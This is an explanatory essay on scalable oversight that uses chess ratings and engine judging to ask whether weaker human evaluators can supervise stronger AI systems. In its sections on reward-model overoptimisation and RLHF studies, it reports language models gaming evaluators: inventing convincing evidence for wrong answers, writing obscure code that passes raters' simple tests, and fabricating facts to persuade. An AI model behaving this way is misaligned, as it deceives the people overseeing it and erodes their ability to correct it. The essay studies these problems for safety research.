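# Humans as Evaluators of Superhuman Players, and the Case for Amplifying Them

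## Background: superhuman play, ratings and the evaluator's job

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Developers train many AI systems on human judgement. People judge a system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards the kind they judged to be good. This works as long as people can tell good work from bad, but their judgements become less reliable once the system is better at the task than they are. Scalable oversight methods are meant to keep the supervision accurate anyway. One family of these methods, amplification, gives the human judge AI help, in the hope that the two together judge better than the person alone.

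In chess and Go, it is easier than in most tasks to tell how far a system exceeds people and whether a particular verdict on its work was right. Machines passed the best humans at both games years ago, the rules determine who wins, and ratings measure each player's strength. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) chose chess as a model system for similar reasons. They added that people of every level still play it, with more than a billion games played online in 2019, and that the playing sites record every move.

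### Two meanings of "game"

Fixed rules determine the result of a board game such as chess. A checkmate wins the game even if no one watching understands how it came about.

The agent-evaluator game is a different kind of contest, which arises whenever developers train a system (the agent) on someone's judgement. The evaluator, which scores the agent's behaviour, can be a person, a model, or a combination of the two. Training rewards the agent for a high score, while the evaluator's job is to give high scores only to behaviour that deserves them. The contest doesn't require anyone to intend it or the agent to want anything, because training strengthens whatever raises the score, and fooling the evaluator raises it just as good work does. Gaming an evaluator means getting a high score for behaviour that the evaluator would reject if it understood it.

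An agent can play both games at once. Suppose a club player judges which of two moves proposed by a chess program is better, and the programmers train the program on the answers. The program is playing chess against its opponent and an agent-evaluator game against the club player. The club player is the weak player here, a term that refers only to skill at the game in question, not to general intelligence. The difference in skill between agent and evaluator is the capability gap. In chess one can measure it through play, though playing well and judging well may turn out to be separate skills.

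### How machines came to outplay people

A chess program, or engine, chooses its moves by tree search. It builds a tree of continuations by listing the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each, then the replies to those, and so on. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each side) produces about 1.5 million lines. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, note that exhaustive calculation has produced perfect play for endgames with at most six pieces, but the full game is far too large for it.

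So the engine has to stop searching at some point and rely on a value estimate, a number for how promising a position looks without further calculation. It passes these estimates back up the tree, assuming each side picks its best continuation, and plays the move with the highest resulting value. Capturing a queen may look excellent one move deep but terrible three moves deep if the capture allows checkmate. Search corrects the first impression, and some schemes for amplifying a human judge use the same idea.

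For decades programmers wrote the rules for estimating a position's value by hand. A knight was worth three pawns, doubled pawns lowered the estimate, and a rook on an open file raised it. Stockfish, an open-source engine, worked this way for years. Its developers removed the last hand-written rules in version 16.1, in 2024, and a neural network now makes the estimate.

Self-play can produce such a network without human advice. The program plays huge numbers of games against itself, and after each batch, training adjusts the network so that its estimates better match how the games ended. Because the opponent is the same program, it is always about equally strong, and the games stay informative as the level rises. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess. Miller and colleagues recount its 100-game match against Stockfish, then the strongest engine,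 in which it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The rules determined the result of every game without an evaluator's judgment, so a rising score meant real strength, at least against opponents of its own kind.

In 1951 Alan Turing wrote a chess program and executed it with pencil and paper. It played like a reasonable beginner. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. A one-point margin over six games is weak evidence of general superiority, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give 2005 as the year by which superhuman chess was beyond dispute. Go took longer, partly because it offers many more legal moves per turn and partly because nobody had written a good formula for estimating the value of a position. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from records of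 human games before it turned to self-play, but AlphaZero learned without them.

### The Elo scale

Chess players measure strength in Elo points, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system. The difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half. For the weaker side,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)),

where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker's. At a gap of 400 the exponent is 1, so the weaker side expects 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 the exponent is 2, and the expectation is 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101, about 1%.

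| Gap in Elo | Weaker side's expected points from 100 games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 36 |
| 200 | 24 |
| 400 | 9 |
| 800 | 1 |

Under the formula, every 400 points of rating difference multiply the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. An expected score is not the same as a chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a point and draws are common among strong players. Nine points from a hundred games could be nine wins and 91 losses, or 18 draws and 82 losses.

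The international chess federation, FIDE, works from printed tables, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to them. The two differ when the rating gap is large. According to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, a grandmaster rated 2650 has an expected score of exactly 100% in the tables against a 1900 player, while the formula gives the weaker player about 1.3%. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed factor, 10 for a grandmaster, times the difference between the actual and expected scores. The grandmaster in this example therefore gains nothing for a win, loses 5 points for a draw and loses 10 for a defeat.

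FIDE (2023) calls the rating scale "an arbitrary one" in its regulations. Only differences between ratings carry information, so adding a thousand points to every player's rating would not change any prediction.

ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first among humans in December 2026 at 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind, a gap at which the Elo formula gives the lower-rated player an expected score of 48%. As a rough guide to ordinary players' ratings, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg reported a mean of 1525 on the playing site Lichess, with a tenth of its players above 2000. Lichess uses a descendant of the Elo system and rates its own pool of players, so its ratings are not directly comparable to FIDE's.

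The engine tester Pohl (2026) lists Stockfish 19 at 3905, but this number can't be compared with Carlsen's FIDE rating. The engines on Pohl's list earn their ratings against other engines, and he fixed Stockfish 19 at 3905 to anchor the scale. Nothing connects that anchor to FIDE's scale. It is therefore not valid to subtract one rating from the other, which would give a gap of 1,101 points and, by the formula, roughly one point for Carlsen in 570 games. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he says engine chess has had no realistic human numbers since engines became superhuman.

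The choice of pool can shift an engine's rating substantially. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), a report from a group of volunteer testers, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, a difference of 264 points. Both lists are for variants of chess that rearrange the starting position.

Thinking time is a better guide to the distance between people and engines because it is a unit both share. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated, without playing a match, that version 11 on an ordinary four-core computer would be about level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of his thinking time. Engines have improved since. The Stockfish team claims a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18, and Pohl's list has the two 30 points apart. The best engines are plainly far above the best humans, but the exact gap in Elo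 is less certain, because any capability gap stated in Elo is trustworthy only when both players' ratings come from the same pool.

Elo has two further limits as a measure of an agent or an evaluator. It reduces strength to a single number and averages over opponents, so it cannot show that a system can beat a world champion yet lose to an amateur. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a Deep Blue like this and asks whether it is good at chess.

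The other caution is that weakened engines, which are convenient stand-ins for weak humans in experiments, do not make the same mistakes as weak humans. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested how often 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different limit on search depth, picked the move a human had actually played. The stronger versions were better predictors for players of almost every level, so limiting an engine's search did not generally make it a better model of weak players.

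### Training on human judgement

Chess supplies its own verdicts. A summary of a medical report does not, and neither does a piece of advice or a plan for an experiment. For work of this kind developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices the developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a number, fitted so that the numbers predict which answer people prefer. The usual form is

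chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, so the reward model in effect gives every answer a rating. Both formulas are cases of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating strengths from paired comparisons. If three people in four prefer A, the fitted difference in scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which corresponds to about 190 Elo points.

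The developers then train the agent against the reward model. The agent produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because it can score far more answers than any team of people could read. As a result, most of the agent's training uses answers that no person has read, scored by a network's prediction of what a person would have said about them.

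Human feedback differs from Elo in how the winner is decided. The rules of chess determine who won a game, but in human feedback the winner is whichever answer the person chose. If people tend to prefer a confident answer to a correct one, the reward model will give confident answers higher scores, and nothing in the data will mark this as a mistake.

Evaluator errors are manageable when the agent is weaker than its judges. Lapses of attention fall in both directions, so more comparisons average them out. But judges of similar skill tend to make the same mistakes when they don't understand the work, and collecting more comparisons from them makes the reward model more confident in the error. Training also concentrates these mistakes, because it reinforces the answers that the evaluator overrates along with the good ones. A more capable agent can also produce more answers that its evaluator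 cannot check.

In chess, human evaluators can both reject good moves and accept bad ones. Miller and colleagues point out that perfect endgame play can look foreign or weird to humans, so the best move may well lose a comparison. A bad move can win if it looks sound and its refutation is several moves away. Whether a move "superficially looks good" depends, they say, on how humans look at chess and not on chess itself. An agent trained to win the comparison is under pressure to learn what looks good to humans.

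In chess, someone can discover an error by playing the position out. For a large piece of software or a long scientific argument, the equivalent check may be slow or expensive, or may come only after people have acted on the answer. Oversight therefore needs to be scalable, meaning that the evaluator's verdicts stay accurate as the capability gap between agent and evaluator widens. An AI helper might make this possible, but the evaluator, who could not check the agent's work alone, then has to check the helper's advice too.

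## The argument that humans are weak players against the systems they evaluate

In *Oversight Leagues* (2022), the researcher Paul Bricman argued that unaided people will eventually lose the agent-evaluator game, however well they play it at first. This is why he wanted a machine as the evaluator. The essay mainly proposes a training scheme, the oversight league, in which agent and evaluator train against each other while the evaluator gets extra help to stay ahead.

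### Bricman's five assumptions

Bricman gives each of his assumptions a name:

1. "AGI Hard, Human Values Harder". Nobody is likely to write down human values exactly before developers deploy AI powerful enough to transform society. The best they can do by then is an imperfect evaluator that models those values approximately.
2. "Linear Capability Ordering". An agent above some threshold of capability can game any fixed evaluator. An agent that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will eventually be able to game it too.
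3. "Humans Are Not True Gamers". People cannot improve as evaluators at an arbitrarily high rate.
4. "Zone of Proximal Development". Agent and evaluator can learn from each other only while the evaluator's lead is fairly small.
5. "Point of No Return". Even a minor lead for the agent is catastrophic, because the agent can use it to secure a lasting advantage without the evaluator noticing.

If every available evaluator is imperfect and a capable agent can game any fixed one, the evaluator has to improve at least as fast as the agent. People can't keep up indefinitely, so Bricman looks for an automated evaluator. He also rules out letting the evaluator fall behind and catch up later, because he thinks even a short lead for the agent is fatal.

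The assumption about a small gap affects whether his league would train properly, not the case against human evaluators. He supports it with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another classifies images as real or fake. These train even though the two networks are never perfectly matched. He adds that ordinary supervised learning works even though an untrained network starts very far behind its training data. If anything, this suggests that the useful gap is wider than he assumes.

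Bricman claims that a sufficiently capable agent would eventually game human oversight, except under "cyborgian schemes for human augmentation". If the claim proved wrong, he would "drop this proposal and go with a mix of agendas involving human amplification", which OpenAI, DeepMind and several smaller organisations were then investigating. The exception and the fallback are nearly the same, because people who could keep up with any agent unaided wouldn't need amplification. The fallback makes sense only if amplified people can keep up where unaided people can't, and Bricman leaves open whether they can.

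### An illustration of overtaking

Suppose both sides of the agent-evaluator game had Elo ratings. An evaluator starts at 2600 and faces an agent that starts at 2000 and gains 200 points a year. These numbers are invented for illustration and are not Bricman's.

| Year | Agent | Fixed evaluator | Evaluator gaining 100 a year | Evaluator gaining 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 2600 | 2600 | 2600 |
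| 3 | 2600 | 2600 | 2900 | 3200 |
| 6 | 3200 | 2600 | 3200 | 3800 |

The agent overtakes the fixed evaluator after 3 years and the evaluator that gains 100 points a year after 6. It never overtakes the one that gains 200. In general,

years until overtaking = starting lead / (agent's yearly gain − evaluator's yearly gain).

An evaluator that gained 180 points a year would stay ahead for 30 years. A larger starting lead would extend that period, but the evaluator can stay ahead indefinitely only if it improves at least as fast as the system it evaluates.

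An agent's expected score against an evaluator rises smoothly as the Elo gap closes, with no jump when the agent overtakes. By the Elo formula, an agent 600 points behind expects about 3 points from 100 games, and an agent 200 points behind expects about 24. If a point stands for getting bad work past the evaluator, the agent in the example succeeds about a quarter of the time against the fixed evaluator after only two years. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so these successes matter even while the evaluator is well ahead.

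### Whether anyone can write human values down

Bricman mostly asserts, rather than argues, that nobody will state human values exactly in time. He says that if someone did, people should discard his scheme and aim at those values directly, but that machine learning is advancing much faster than ethics. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) likewise starts from the view that human preferences are too complex to codify.

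This seems the safest of the five assumptions, and it is the one that chess cannot test, because the rules define winning exactly. Board games can show whether a weak evaluator keeps up with a strong agent when the goal is clear, but not whether the evaluator has the right goal.

### Training against a fixed evaluator

The claim that a capable agent can game any fixed evaluator is easier to test. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimise against a fixed reward model before the results get worse. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true quality of an answer. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to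 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it rates highest. With both methods the proxy's score went on rising, while true quality rose, peaked and then fell. These formulas fitted the curves:

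best-of-n: quality gained = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality gained = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's answers have drifted from the original model's. The constant α governs the initial rise and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed it on values up to 60,000.

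Gao and colleagues think the decline in true quality comes mostly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length and continues to do so past the point where it helps. If the proxy's score were instead true quality plus well-behaved noise, some of the optimisation would go into selecting answers that the noise happened to overrate, which would slow the rise in true quality but not reverse it.

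Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. The size of the agent mattered much less. When Gao and colleagues compared agents with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, true quality peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy score and true quality was also almost the same. This fits poorly with Bricman's claim that the threshold depends on the agent's capability, because in this experiment the more capable agent needed about as much optimisation to defeat the evaluator.

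The comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought neither model was powerful enough to manipulate its evaluator. They warned that their formulas might break down for agents that could. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes models closer to such agents, whose behaviour tracks features of the oversight process as well as the reward. The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality.

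Developers need not leave the evaluator fixed. Gao and colleagues calculated what happens if they divide the training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Each stage covers a distance of d/k, and adding up the stages gives

quality gained = d(α − β log d + β log k).

At a given distance, the benefit of retraining grows only with the logarithm of k. But the formula implies that the peak moves outward in proportion to k, because each stage can run up to its own peak. The calculation assumes that α and β are the same at every stage, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become very short. If it is roughly right, it supports Bricman's view that an evaluator must not stay fixed and gives some hope that regular retraining is enough.

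The fresh labels in this calculation come from a gold model that is right by definition, whereas human labellers would repeat their mistakes when giving new labels. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

Collecting more labels of the same kind also helps surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For a simplified mathematical model they proved that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

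√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, or d² in the earlier notation. Allowing much more divergence than about log M risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

The experiments fit this curve well when the labels were clean, with R² (the share of variation that the curve explains) between 0.97 and 0.99. R² fell to about 0.95 or 0.96 when added noise changed a third of the labels. In several of the tests, a plain logarithm fits almost as well as its square root, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. Growth in proportion to M, or to the square root of M, fits far worse.

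Aouad and colleagues used no human raters or reinforcement learning, and compared only answers from the original model. Their result therefore doesn't rule out larger benefits from new labels on the trained agent's own answers, which the retraining calculation assumes. But it suggests that a developer cannot strengthen a reward model much just by paying for more comparisons of the kind it already has.

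### Training against human raters

No person was fooled in any of these experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same thing happens to people. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

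For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and the other was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that people checking programs mostly write a few simple tests.

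After the training, 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They approved outputs from after the training more often, but the training barely changed how often the outputs were correct.

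| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

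The raters tried just as hard with the trained models, and they spent slightly longer on the programs those models wrote. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. Their programs were harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which wrong programs could often pass. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on these models. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often.

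The time limit explains part of the raters' weakness. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which takes around a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace. Raters had three minutes, which was enough to look things up but not to read the whole passage. Wen and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability, so their results don't show how the rate of deception changes with the capability gap.

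Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raised a more serious problem. They found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. The agent therefore couldn't learn to be right, and the evaluator couldn't reward it for being right, so training could improve little besides the plausibility of its arguments.

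Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both sides the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. In a control run, they cut the text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking didn't come back. This doesn't support their claim that the missing text alone caused the original reward hacking. The newer model or the added reasoning must have made some difference.

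Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task they found milder truncation, which affected about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. Chandna and colleagues replied that the original paper had presented the set-up as ordinary practice and mentioned none of this.

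The human measurements still matter because raters did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. How often ordinary training produces such models is an open question. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say it has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than Bricman's. Training is likely to produce misleading answers when the evaluator cannot see the evidence that would settle the question and the agent cannot easily improve its work. Once the agent and the evaluator both had the passage, answering correctly became a good way to score well. But because both received it, the result doesn't show how much informing the evaluator alone would have helped.

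In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), language models rewarded only for shifting a receiver's belief became more persuasive but also invented more facts. On test cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, the model facing a stubborn receiver made up about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Its rate of using false information reached 0.73 when it trained against a neutral receiver and nearly 1.0 against a stubborn one. So making an evaluator harder to convince doesn't necessarily make it harder to game. These models were rewarded directly for persuasion, so the effect should be weaker where evaluators are at least trying to reward good work.

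### Whether skill lies on one line

Bricman defines an evaluator's capability as its ability to avoid being gamed. It is almost a tautology, then, that an agent more capable than the evaluator can game it. The substantive assumption is that agents and evaluators can be placed on a single scale, and that an agent moves up it as it gets better at its task.

One reader of the essay offered a counterexample to the assumption that players can be ranked on a single line. If an agent can game a very strong evaluator, someone could build a crude evaluator that rejects anything from an agent with that exact source code. Almost every other agent could fool the crude evaluator, but the agent that beats the strong evaluator could not. Bricman agreed that this was probably his most fragile assumption, though he doubted that training would produce such an evaluator. In the essay, he concedes that an evaluator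 might be ahead of the agent in some kinds of interaction and behind in others. He thinks this matters less if intelligence is very general, because a player that is better at one thing will then tend to be better at everything, and the single line is a fair approximation.

In Go, weaker players have beaten superhuman programs by exploiting particular blind spots. This is somewhat encouraging for weak evaluators, but they have blind spots too. An evaluator has to catch every kind of bad work, because an agent needs to find only one that gets through. An evaluator that is better on average can therefore still lose, which is roughly what happened to the proxy reward models when optimisation moved the answers outside their training data.

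Judging may also take less skill than acting. Suppose the evaluator in the illustration judges as well as a player 400 points stronger than itself. The agent then takes 5 years to overtake the fixed evaluator instead of 3. A constant advantage only delays the problem. For the evaluator to stay ahead, its advantage would have to grow at least as fast as the gap between the agent's playing strength and its own.

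### How fast a human evaluator can improve

The claim that people can't improve at an arbitrarily high rate is hard to deny if taken literally. No way of training human chess players kept pace with the programs. But Bricman's argument needs a stronger claim, that agents will keep improving faster than their evaluators for long enough to overtake them. If the agent in the illustration stopped improving at 2500, even the fixed evaluator would stay ahead. Chess programs did improve past the human level, which favours Bricman's claim, but they had exact rules to learn from and most agents don't.

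It is harder to say what counts as a human evaluator. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues could run the code and write their own tests, so they already had machine help. Better tools could improve their judgement even if their programming skill stayed the same. Bricman's premise is plausible for a person with no tools, but few people evaluate software that way, and his exception for augmentation has no clear boundary. How fast human evaluators can improve therefore depends partly on how fast their tools improve and on whether they can tell when the tools are wrong.

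### Whether an evaluator can recover a lost lead

Bricman considers whether an evaluator that has fallen behind the agent could catch up. He suggests that extra help might let it do so, or that the evaluator might signal developers to restore an earlier version of the agent. He is sceptical, partly because he imagines an evaluator that doesn't plan ahead or act on its own. He also notes that restoring an earlier version raises the problem of corrigibility, which is whether a system lets people correct it.

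In the experiments described so far, developers who noticed that true quality had peaked could easily have recovered by going back to a saved copy of the model from that point. Marklund and colleagues observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. At least for present systems doing limited tasks, this counts against Bricman's claim that even a minor lead is catastrophic.

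Recovery requires someone to notice the problem. Wen and colleagues point out that developers usually catch a bad model by checking a few outputs themselves, and that this check fails if the outputs mislead the developers too. Recovery also requires that the model hasn't already done anything irreversible. A model that has only written some wrong answers probably hasn't, but one with access to money or computer networks might have.

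For sufficiently capable agents, Marklund and colleagues come closer to Bricman's view. They prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex environment tends to end in catastrophe. Simple or even random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because the danger comes from extraordinary competence. Unlike Bricman, they would limit the agent's capabilities. They argue that, with the objective fixed, the right limit both averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. In the illustration, developers would hold the agent below 2600 instead of trying to raise the evaluator's level.

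## Whether a weaker player can judge stronger play

The example of an agent overtaking its evaluator gave the evaluator a single rating, but the skill a judge needs depends on what the judge has to decide. A weaker player watching a stronger one might have to say who won, how strong the player is over many games, whether a particular move is good, or whether the player is trying to win at all.

### Results, strength, moves and intentions

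Anyone who knows the rules of chess can say who won, and measuring strength takes little more than adding up results. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, gathered 4.78 million recorded games and found that a player rated 100 points above the opponent won about 70% of the games that had a winner. If 30 of every 100 games are draws, the stronger player scores 64 of the 100 possible points, as the Elo formula predicts. After about 30 games, an advantage of that size is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling skill from luck. A single game is much less reliable. The same collection includes a win by a player rated 1551 over one rated 2573.

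Results can also rank players far above any human, as long as those players have strong enough opponents. AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. By the Elo formula, that score means a gap of about 360 points. Anyone can see the gap from the score, but people could not have measured it by playing the programs themselves, because they would lose every game, as *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* points out.

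Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) observe in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can easily check whether a chess program won but cannot establish whether its individual moves were right. Players choosing between moves suggested by advisers face the same difficulty.

Judging intentions can require information that isn't on the board. In the last classical game of the 2018 world championship, Magnus Carlsen offered Fabiano Caruana a draw although an engine put Carlsen about a pawn ahead. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (Anbarci and Ismail, 2022) counts the offer as a loss of one pawn. But Carlsen was much better at fast chess, and he won the fast tiebreak games 3–0. Even with a stronger engine, a judge who saw only the position would have concluded that he had stopped trying to win the match, when he had only stopped trying to win that game.

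Anbarci and Ismail want tournaments to break ties by adding up how much each player's moves lose according to an engine. They reject using the average loss per move because a player could lower it by prolonging a drawn game with easy, accurate moves. Players could therefore game the average even though the engine used to calculate it is far stronger than they are.

Most other work doesn't produce results as quick and certain as a game's. People can't score a forecast until they know the outcome. If a court jails a suspect, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime on bail. In cases like these, the evaluator has to judge the work itself, which is closer to judging a single move than to reading a score.

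### Judging a move and finding one

Hopes for human oversight often rest on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Checking a completed sudoku takes much less effort than solving one, and a judge might likewise recognise good work without being able to produce it.

A weaker chess player can judge the result of stronger play. A beginner can recognise a checkmate that no beginner could have forced. But a weaker player cannot judge single moves as well, because anyone who could judge every move perfectly could also play perfectly, by judging each of the 35 or so legal moves in a typical position and choosing the best. Comparing moves two at a time has the same problem, because 34 comparisons would find the best of 35. Judging moves with full accuracy therefore takes nearly all the skill of finding them. The problem also applies to a winning line of several moves, since the judge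 has to consider every reply the loser might have made, unless two opposing engines can narrow the search.

The argument applies to perfect judges. A less accurate judge may still be useful, because its errors on single moves could cancel out over hundreds of moves.

### Ranking champions with a weaker engine

In 2006 the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess engine Crafty to compare 14 world champions. Crafty's rating was about 2620, lower than many of the champions', and readers objected that it was too weak to judge them. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) investigated the objection and concluded that an engine can rank players sensibly without being stronger than they are.

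Guid and colleagues took the games of the world championship matches and skipped the first 12 moves of each. They also left out positions that were already clearly won or lost, where players tend to prefer a safe move to the strongest one. In each remaining position, Crafty evaluated the champion's move and its own preferred move. The champion's score was the average difference between the two evaluations, and a lower score was better.

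They then made the judge weaker by reducing its search depth from 12 half-moves (single turns by one player) to two. The workshop version, *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of Chess Champions?* (2007), reports that Capablanca and Kramnik stayed near the top and Euwe and Steinitz near the bottom even when Crafty looked only two or three half-moves ahead. In 100 random samples of 500 positions per player, Capablanca had the best average score 96 times. Crafty's evaluations of individual positions varied considerably with depth. Many of the other champions' scores were too close to rank them firmly.

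Guid and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Each position has one best move and N inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability P and the judge finds it with probability J. Whoever misses it picks one of the inferior moves at random. The judge gives the player credit when they choose the same move, which happens with probability

credit = P × J + (1 − P) × (1 − J)/N.

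With N = 10 and a judge that finds the best move 70% of the time, the credit comes out like this:

| Player | Best moves actually played | Moves the judge credits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 63.3% |
| B | 80% | 56.6% |
| C | 70% | 49.9% |

All three figures are too low, but the order is right, and the judge does not favour C, who is about as strong as the judge. In this model, the order stays right as long as the judge finds the best move more often than random guessing would, which is one time in 11. A weak judge mainly needs more evidence. This judge needs about 430 moves from each player to separate A from B by two standard errors, while a perfect judge needs about 100.

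The model assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the players' mistakes. Suppose a fourth player always chose the judge's favourite move. It would find the best move 70% of the time, no better than C, but the judge would credit all of its moves. The champions had not trained on Crafty's scores, so they had no tendency to share its errors. An agent trained on its evaluator's scores does tend to share the evaluator's errors, and averaging over more moves doesn't correct for this.

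Stronger engines gave broadly the same ranking. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with Rybka 3, then one of the strongest programs. Unlike Crafty, Rybka put Kasparov ahead of Karpov, and it gave Fischer a much better score. A player's style also affects the score. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that a quiet player is likely to score better than a tactician who steers the game into difficult positions where the opponent may go wrong. Guid and Bratko accept that Capablanca's result partly reflects his taste for simple positions. Nobody knows the true order of the champions, so agreement between engines shows that the ranking is stable but not that it is correct.

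### Errors in solved endgames

Computers have solved some chess endgames, so the correct moves in them are known. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used these solutions to check 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by masters in international tournaments. A move counted as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

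The strongest influence on the blunder rate was how many blunders the position offered. Anderson and colleagues divided the number of blunders by the number of legal moves to get what they called the blunder potential, β. This formula roughly fitted the data:

chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β),

where c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the masters.

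| Blunder potential | Amateurs' blunder rate under the formula | Masters' blunder rate under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the error rate more than lowering the rating by 600 points did. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3, although the two ratings come from different pools. In three-minute games, the blunder rate hardly changed once a player had more than about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to get it wrong, presumably because they were unsure.

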